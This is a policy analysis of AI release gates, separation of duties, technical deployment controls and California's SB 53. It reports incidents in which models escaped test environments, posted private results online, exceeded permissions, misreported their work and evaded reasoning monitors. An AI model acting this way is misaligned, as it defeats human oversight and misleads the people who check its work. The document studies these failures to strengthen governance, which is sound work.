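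Reviewers can also get used to approving when nearly every release is acceptable, and this is harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a safety report is a different task, but an approver who has seen fifty sound reports is probably less alert when reading the next one. In the earlier calculation, if the second reviewer approves four out of five reports without looking, the pair misses 16.8% of faults instead of 4%.

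Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A developer could similarly send its approvers an occasional report with a planted fault, such as test results from the wrong build, and count how many they catch. This would take little work, and the count would be a better measure of how carefully approvers review reports than the number of signatures on a form.

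Emergencies are a legitimate reason to bypass a second approver. If users are extracting instructions for a weapon from a model, the engineer on duty should be able to switch it off at once. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for its advisory group to review urgent risks. But a company might also treat a competitor's launch as an emergency. One solution is to let a single person restrict or withdraw a model but always require two to widen access. If a company allows emergency releases, each permission should expire within days unless the normal approvers confirm it, and the auditor should see every one.

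A small developer with eight staff can't give seven duties to seven teams, and the American studies suggest that small firms have more control problems in general. The developer can still separate the most dangerous pairs of duties. One person could build and maintain the safeguards, a second could evaluate the model and monitor it in use, a third could approve releases, and a fourth could control the servers. An outsider would do the audit. This arrangement respects every prohibition in the table with four employees, but it would be harder to maintain when one of them was away.

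## How do staged release gates turn a policy into a block?

Separation of duties determines who must agree to a release, and a release gate specifies when they must agree and on what evidence. Without a gate, even an independent and thorough evaluation team can deliver its results after customers have the model.

### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has six parts. The table applies them to Plover 3, the model from the imaginary developer Fernhill, whose engineers served the public an untested build.

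| Part | What it requires | Fernhill's gate for public release |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Tests and limits that staff write down before testing starts | Harmful answers to no more than 2% of 1,000 set prompts |
| Evidence file | Results that belong to one exact version | Test logs for the build with fingerprint 7c1e |
| Named approver | A person or body that answers for the decision | The Release Committee |
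| Default of "no" | The model stays where it is until the approval arrives | Operations staff keep the public service closed to the build |
| Expiry date | The approval lapses after a set time or a relevant change | 90 days, or sooner if engineers change the filters |
| Way back | Someone can restrict access if monitoring finds trouble | The engineer on duty can return users to Plover 2.5 |

Staff need to settle the criteria early because almost any limit looks arbitrary once a model has narrowly missed it. If Plover 3 had given 23 harmful answers instead of 8, someone would have argued that three answers over the limit hardly mattered, or that a few of the 23 were borderline. Both points might be fair, but they belong in a request for a waiver.

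The default matters most when people are busy. If a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, a reviewer who is ill or hasn't finished reading has in effect agreed to it. If the default is "no", the same reviewer holds up the launch. Because such delays will annoy colleagues, a company that wants the gate to last should probably appoint a deputy reviewer.

An approval should expire because the evidence behind it goes out of date as attackers find new jailbreaks and engineers connect the model to new tools. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI similarly commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. But a missed review would not take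 the model offline, as an expired approval would.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In what appears to be its own account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions instead of judging each one alone. Versions that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in later use. A gate should require this kind of work before a model returns, because otherwise the model would only face the tests that missed the problem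 the first time.

### From research to the public

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 describes three stages. The last, external deployment, covers both limited and general deployment, so it isn't clear that a model must pass another gate between release to chosen customers and release to everyone else.

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI describes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A structured safety argument for large training runs; attempts to break out of the test environment; monitoring | How strong the argument has to be, and which results block a run |
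| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; misuse filters | The pass marks, and whether outsiders test first |
| Limited deployment | Vetting of the people who get stronger capabilities | Who qualifies, and when wider access is safe |
| General deployment | More evaluations, automated attacks and a system card; outside tests for the most capable models | Which models count as most capable, how long testing lasts, and which results stop a release |

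In the research stage, training systems have no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI also needs monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an agent in training exploited a gap in how internet addresses were handled to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

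Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case is an argument that a system is safe "in a given context". A safety case for training a model in a sealed environment therefore wouldn't justify giving it access to employees' messages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

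Under the guidelines, several senior people review a run's safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists them as the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade other models, because withdrawing the model alone would leave that output in its successors.

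The guidelines call for evidence that would also help an auditor. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further work. Each developer apparently chooses its own thresholds. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy all of them and still have no safety case for release.

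Before OpenAI uses a model internally, it tests the model for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of employees' coding work to see how the model behaves. It also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. Staff who use the model through Codex, the company's coding tool, must by default use an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

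This gate doesn't necessarily include outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked companies whether external safety tests came before broad internal deployment. One company had finished them beforehand, another finished them afterwards, and a third had completed only certain tests in time. Results that arrive after internal deployment can still inform the decision on public release, but they come too late to protect the company's own systems.

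For external deployment, OpenAI adds automated attacks on its safeguards, further evaluations and, for the most capable models, outside testing. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. These alerts are probably some of the best evidence in the process, because employees were doing real work and the model had fewer signs that it was being tested. Limited deployment happens mainly through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for life sciences, which give stronger capabilities to specialists OpenAI has vetted.

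Models may behave differently in use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a scenario one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and the effect on behaviour is hard to predict. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. They were less useful for predicting how often a given model would misbehave, which is what a numerical limit at a release gate is meant to control.

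### A meeting or a lock

A procedural gate depends on staff waiting until a committee meets and approves the model. Fernhill had this kind of gate, and an engineer got past it, apparently without noticing. A technical gate is part of the serving system, which won't start a version that lacks the required approvals.

Google sells such a control, called Binary Authorization, to customers who run software on its cloud. Google's documentation describes roughly this sequence:

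1. The build system packages the software and computes a digest, a fingerprint of the package's exact contents.
2. People or automated tools carry out the required checks on that package.
3. For each check it passes, the person or tool responsible uses a private cryptographic key to sign a statement containing the digest. Google calls this statement an attestation.
4. Someone asks the cloud platform to run the package.
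5. The platform looks up the owner's policy, which lists whose attestations the package needs.
6. The platform uses the matching public keys to check that each signature is genuine and refers to the same digest. If one is missing or wrong, it refuses to run the package and logs the attempt.

At Fernhill, the committee would have signed an approval for the fingerprint 7c1e. The compressed copy had the fingerprint b94d, so the serving system would have rejected it on 20 May, whatever the engineer had written on the ticket. Fernhill would have avoided 42 days of deviation, and the engineer would have learned of the rule immediately.

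A signature shows only that someone with the key signed. If the committee approves weak evidence, the technical gate still lets the model through, and there is no separation of duties if one engineer holds every key. Google provides an emergency override ("breakglass") and a trial mode that records violations without blocking anything. An auditor should check which mode was on and who used the override. The auditor should also check who could edit the policy, because the engineer who wants to deploy a model shouldn't be able to delete the signature requirement.

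Fernhill would need to sign the model weights together with the filter settings, standing instructions and permitted tools. Otherwise an engineer could switch off a filter and the serving system would still accept the model as approved. Signing everything makes small changes slower, though an automated system could test and sign the routine ones within minutes.

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have shown publicly that it enforces its release conditions this way. Google has described an internal version of Binary Authorization that checks whether staff have reviewed code before it runs in the company's data centres. Google hasn't published evidence that the same system checks for the evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework.

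The nearest public example is OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026. It connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research systems, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works at the infrastructure level, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. Control Room is also rightly designed so that the models stop if it fails.

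But Control Room stops work already running, whereas a release gate keeps a model from starting. Control Room also covers research, not the service customers use. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act, and OpenAI hasn't made clear how much of September's two and a half hours was spent deciding, so it's hard to know how much time the system would have saved.

An outside auditor could test a technical gate quite easily. The auditor would ask the developer to deploy a harmless build without a signature, then check that the system rejected it and logged the attempt. The test would take an afternoon and reveal nothing about the model. It wouldn't rule out the possibility that models could reach customers without passing through the gate, so the auditor would still need a complete list of deployments.

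### Astra held back

OpenAI's decisions about two Astra models are the best recent evidence that a gate can hold at a leading developer.

The first was the pause on GPT-6 Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the pause to 7 August 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. Each job stayed stopped by default until its environment was ready.

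OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. This was a limited deployment inside a broader one, since the public could use the model without full access to those capabilities.

The second decision came later that month, when OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

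| Decision | What OpenAI reports | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of Astra work, August | Jobs stayed stopped until they met new security standards | Very little without internal job records |
| Limits on Astra's cyber features, September | Only vetted users get the full capabilities | Whether the public version refuses; not the full list of people with access |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model regressed on deception and on staying within its permissions | That no public release followed; not the test results or who blocked it |

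OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra is believable, partly because a developer has little to gain from announcing that its newest model is less honest than the last one. But outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a limit that OpenAI had set beforehand or whether executives saw disappointing results and decided against a launch. Sam Altman described the decision as "normal course" and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. Companies often drop weak products, and doing so doesn't show that a safety gate would stop a model that customers badly wanted.

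It is hard to tell whether the August decision would have gone the same way without public pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The attack was already a public scandal, but the framework also required safeguards during development at the Critical level, so OpenAI had a written reason to act as well as a reputational one.

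By late September, OpenAI had just paused other training after the chatbot incident, and releasing a model with known problems in the same areas would have looked reckless. Florida's attorney general also asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, but he announced this on the day the press reported the decision, so it probably wasn't the cause. OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI could reuse the base model. In the earlier inequality, C was small and L was unusually large.

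OpenAI does sometimes stop a model before the public knows of a problem. It pulled back the model that had posted its results on GitHub when neither that incident nor the attack on Hugging Face was public. It also described its autumn pause as commercially costly. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that OpenAI complained about having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But nobody has yet seen one of its gates block a release in the case the written rule exists for, when stopping would be expensive, the evidence is ambiguous and the public is unaware.

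Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, found only "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to carry out its oversight role. That role includes its safety committee's power to halt releases. If the committee's minutes showed that it had discussed GPT-6.1 Astra before management decided, the case that the gate works would be much stronger.

### How gates fail

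GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, makes it harder to know what blocked its predecessor. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

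Leaving out obstacles sounds a lot like the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1. A rule that no model may report on its work less honestly than its predecessor might have blocked both models. The release of GPT-6.2 could be justified if its regression was smaller, if OpenAI had cared mainly about the earlier model's habit of exceeding its permissions, or if stronger monitoring made up for the regression. But OpenAI hadn't published a limit in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI changed it.

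A fixed release test can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. A developer should be able to replace a bad test, but it should do so before testing the next model, and should run the old and new tests together at least once. The choice of measure would also need care in OpenAI's recent proposal for industry-wide gates. InfoCom reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability limit, measured partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

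A more ordinary failure is testing an earlier version than the one released, because engineers keep improving the model while safety teams test it. OpenAI tested some of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards on its predecessors, and Google first answered questions about Deep Think by citing evaluations of the underlying model. A gate can allow this if the file names the version tested and someone checks how it differs from the release version. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed the models' refusal boundaries after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Such a change improves safety but still produces a new configuration, so the final evidence should come from tests of that configuration.

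Time pressure can make the evidence less reliable even when staff complete every test. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder identifies as OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

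He had a point, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions in hours. Automation helps less with the discoveries that took two months, which depend on people following up something odd. Outside testers still seem to have been short of time in 2026, when SecureBio got four days with Astra instead of the promised five. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements slow the pace of releases, and it has clearly delayed some, but it doesn't seem to have promised a minimum testing period. A gate could include one that starts when testers receive the final build. A late change would then take days from the product team's schedule rather than the testers'.

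A developer can also avoid a gate by calling a release something else. If the strict conditions apply only to a "public launch", a preview for selected customers may need no approval, which is close to the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. The remedy is to define each gate by who can use the model and what it can access, regardless of what the release is called. For example, a rule might require full approval once anyone outside the company can use the model, or once 50 outsiders can.

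### Do approval boards make software safer?

The main evidence against adding approvals comes from ordinary software. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that is now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on four years of these surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Respondents reported how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from a failure, what share of changes caused a problem that needed fixing, and how their organisation approved changes.

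In one study, teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly, but their share of failed changes was no lower. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better overall. The study concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all. DORA's 2019 report, based on nearly 1,000 respondents, found that organisations with heavy formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and again found no sign that it reduced failures.

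A plausible explanation is that board members know less about a change than the people who wrote it, and decide from a summary. Delay can also make things worse, because a team that waits three weeks for a meeting will save up its changes and release them together. When a large batch fails, it's harder to find the cause.

The surveys can't show that boards caused the poor results. Organisations with old, fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board, perhaps after a serious outage. Respondents also rated their own organisations, and they weren't a random sample, because DORA recruited them partly by asking people to pass the survey on. Still, a company that believes its approval board prevents failures should have expected fewer failures somewhere in this data, but the surveys didn't find any such reduction.

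The result applies poorly to rare and severe harms, mainly because the surveys count all failures equally. Suppose 15% of changes fail and one change in 1,000 fails disastrously. A board that prevented half the disasters would lower the failure rate from 15% to 14.95%. No survey of this kind would detect so small a drop, although it might be the only improvement that mattered.

The costs differ as well. If a typical failed change costs $20,000 to fix and 15% of changes fail, preventing every failure would save an average of $3,000 per change, which wouldn't justify weeks of delay. The hypothetical developer that loses $10 million a day would pay $140 million for a two-week gate. If a disastrous release would do $100 billion of damage, the gate pays for itself by lowering the chance of disaster by

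$140 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster that precisely, so the calculation can't prove that any particular gate is worthwhile. It does show why a company might sensibly accept a delay for a new frontier model that it would never accept for a change to its website. Software teams can also usually undo a bad change within hours, while a stolen set of weights or a successful attack stays stolen or successful.

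The surveys are a better guide to designing a gate. A committee that meets monthly to read summaries would probably slow an AI developer down without catching much, for the same reasons as in software. DORA recommends peer review and automated tests that run with every change, and a technical gate can enforce both. A developer could handle the thousands of small changes to filters and instructions this way, and keep the slow, expensive review for new models, greater capabilities and wider access. Someone would have to decide which changes count as small, and Fernhill's engineer thought compressing a model was a small change.

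## What does the law add when a developer breaks its own rule?

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own release conditions may also be breaking California law. The state's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write the frameworks themselves, and the law doesn't require an independent check before a release.

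### What SB 53 requires

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

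The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews the evidence before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer can promise a 2% limit on harmful answers or promise only to consider the test results.

A developer can also weaken its promise later, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could amend a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish the amendment weeks afterwards. A court might well refuse to let a developer rely on an unpublished rule, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

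The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be part of a system card, summarises the risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps taken under the framework. This gives investigators a dated public statement to compare with internal records.

The law also defines "deploy" more clearly than some company policies do. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for a dozen customers would usually count as deployment. In the dispute over early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the legal question would be what the partners were mainly doing with the model, not whether they were "the public".

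SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them.

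### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The case would be civil, so the Attorney General would presumably have to meet the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". For a broken release condition, the text implies four things to prove:

1. The company was a large frontier developer and the model was a frontier model.
2. The condition belonged to the framework that the company had adopted under SB 53, in the version that applied on the day.
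3. The event that triggers the condition had occurred.
4. The company hadn't done what the condition required.

The text doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed, that the model was dangerous, or that the company meant to break the rule. Those facts would matter mainly to the size of the penalty.

The third point is likely to be the hardest. If a condition applies once a model reaches a threshold, the state could try to show that the company misjudged the model. But if it applies once the company *determines* that the model has reached the threshold, the state might lose simply because the company never made that determination.

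In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a court would have to interpret one sentence of OpenAI's framework. Good faith wouldn't be a complete defence for OpenAI, because the good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to comply. A judge who found the sentence ambiguous could still accept OpenAI's reading or impose a small penalty.

Fernhill, the imaginary developer, would be easier to prosecute if it were large enough and its SB 53 framework included the rule. The rule required an evaluation of each public version, and Fernhill served the untested build r8 for 42 days. The system card is a harder case. Its 0.8% result was accurate for r7, but readers would naturally take it to describe the model they were using. Fernhill could argue that its staff believed the two builds were equivalent, and the state could answer that it was unreasonable not to check. The statute doesn't explain how to count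 violations, so the maximum penalty for serving r8 could be $1 million if the release counts as one violation, or $42 million if each day counts separately.

To bring that case, the state would need Fernhill's serving records, and SB 53 gives it no routine access to them. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither kind of report would reveal an untested build that caused no incident.

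The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, wouldn't clearly meet the definition.

### Employees as a source of evidence

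Because the state can't routinely inspect records, it depends heavily on reports from employees. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, which includes a breach of the company's framework. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to show that a breach was dangerous.

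The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside assessors. For example, an engineer who showed a confidential log to an outside assessor such as Apollo Research couldn't rely on the protection as safely as one who sent the same log to the Attorney General.

Fernhill's engineer might not qualify as a covered employee under SB 53, because the engineer's job was to make the model cheaper to run. California's older whistleblower law still protects employees who aren't covered if they report violations of SB 53. An amendment removed contractors from the new protections before the bill passed, though a contractor may well run the tests or maintain the servers.

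A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it through that process.

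The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these employee reports each year from January 2027. This may give the first indication of how often staff suspect a breach, although a low number could also mean they are afraid to report one.

### The audit that California dropped

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The requirement, which is not in the final law, would have started in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

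The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that lawmakers later made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exception. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries to the state.

Dropping the audits probably matters more than reducing the fine. Even a $10 million fine would only equal what one day's delay costs the hypothetical developer in the earlier deterrence calculation, whereas a yearly audit could greatly raise the chance of detection. Auditors would also have produced the evidence that the Attorney General now has to obtain by subpoena or from a whistleblower.

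OpenAI opposed SB 53 when it was a bill, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company now wanted tougher rules.

### Other laws, bills and a voluntary accord

Most of the other measures also let developers write their own rules, but they differ on who checks and what happens after a breach.

| Measure | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Must an outsider check? | Sanction | From when |
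|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, through an annual independent audit | Civil penalties | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Neither creates this duty | SB 813: only for developers that volunteer; AB 1405: no, it regulates auditors | None for breaking a framework | Introduced in 2025 |
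| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Outside evaluation of some models, with exceptions; no general compliance audit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | A pledge of internal controls | A pledge to use outside auditors | None in law | September 2026 |

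Illinois SB 315 comes closest to the audit requirement that California dropped. Its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether they can see serving records and test logs.

The two California bills concern the auditing profession. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence and conduct. Such measures could make audits more reliable, but they wouldn't force a reluctant developer to undergo one.

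The EU has the largest potential fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3% of it, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the fine applies to breaches of the AI Act, and the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The Code's outside evaluators mainly test models and safeguards, not whether the company followed its own rules.

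The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes outside auditing but has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI counts embedded assessments towards the accord, but these assessments don't test release conditions.

Federal law could also weaken the state measures. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would override state AI laws without setting federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. By its own terms, SB 53 won't apply where federal law overrides it.

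### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over OpenAI's safety practices relies mainly on laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. He sued on 16 November.

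IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

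In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

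Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

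The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Its opening paragraphs don't mention a breach of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, and press reports list no separate SB 53 claim. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But an allegation that OpenAI broke "internal policies" is broader and vaguer than an allegation that it broke a particular condition in its framework.

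The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine, while the suit asks for court-ordered changes. Because the attack happened during testing, the state would also have to identify a promise about testing or internal use in OpenAI's framework and prove under SB 53 that the company broke it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of leaving "detailed questions" about the scale of the problem unanswered.

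OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's work since the attack and promised to keep cooperating with Bonta's office. The company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, which may count in its favour when a court considers what changes to order. But neither these steps nor other labs' problems show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

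IBTimes UK noted after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim, and none seems to have done so by December. No public SB 53 action seems to have followed the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex either. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the absence of a case doesn't mean that the state accepted OpenAI's explanation.

### Does legal force reward thin promises?

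A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires developers to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded by promising less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, because it lists levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore holds Anthropic to the vaguer document, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed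 it to be easy to follow.

In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), by contrast, Anthropic said its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its view of best practice, including where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

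Keeping voluntary commitments in a separate document from the legally required framework weakens enforcement. If Anthropic missed a deadline that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state would struggle to show that the company had broken its SB 53 framework. There is still a reasonable case for two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal may not publish the goal at all.

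However, SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern, including the voluntary policy. If a company falsely claimed to have run a test that its voluntary policy required, the Attorney General could pursue the false claim even if skipping the test was legal. The state has this power only once the company has made a statement about keeping its promises.

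Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards. In Gallagher's paraphrase, he argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. The biology tests that Anthropic's models outgrew support his point, since a law that named those tests might still require them.

Gallagher accepts that lawmakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. She would give the job to an expert body, and cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for competing private regulators licensed by government. But Ball's argument doesn't count against independent checking, because an auditor can test whether a company followed its own rule without deciding what the rule should be. California's earlier draft would have required this kind of audit.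 It wouldn't strengthen weak promises, but it would at least show which companies had made substantial ones.

### New York City's audit law

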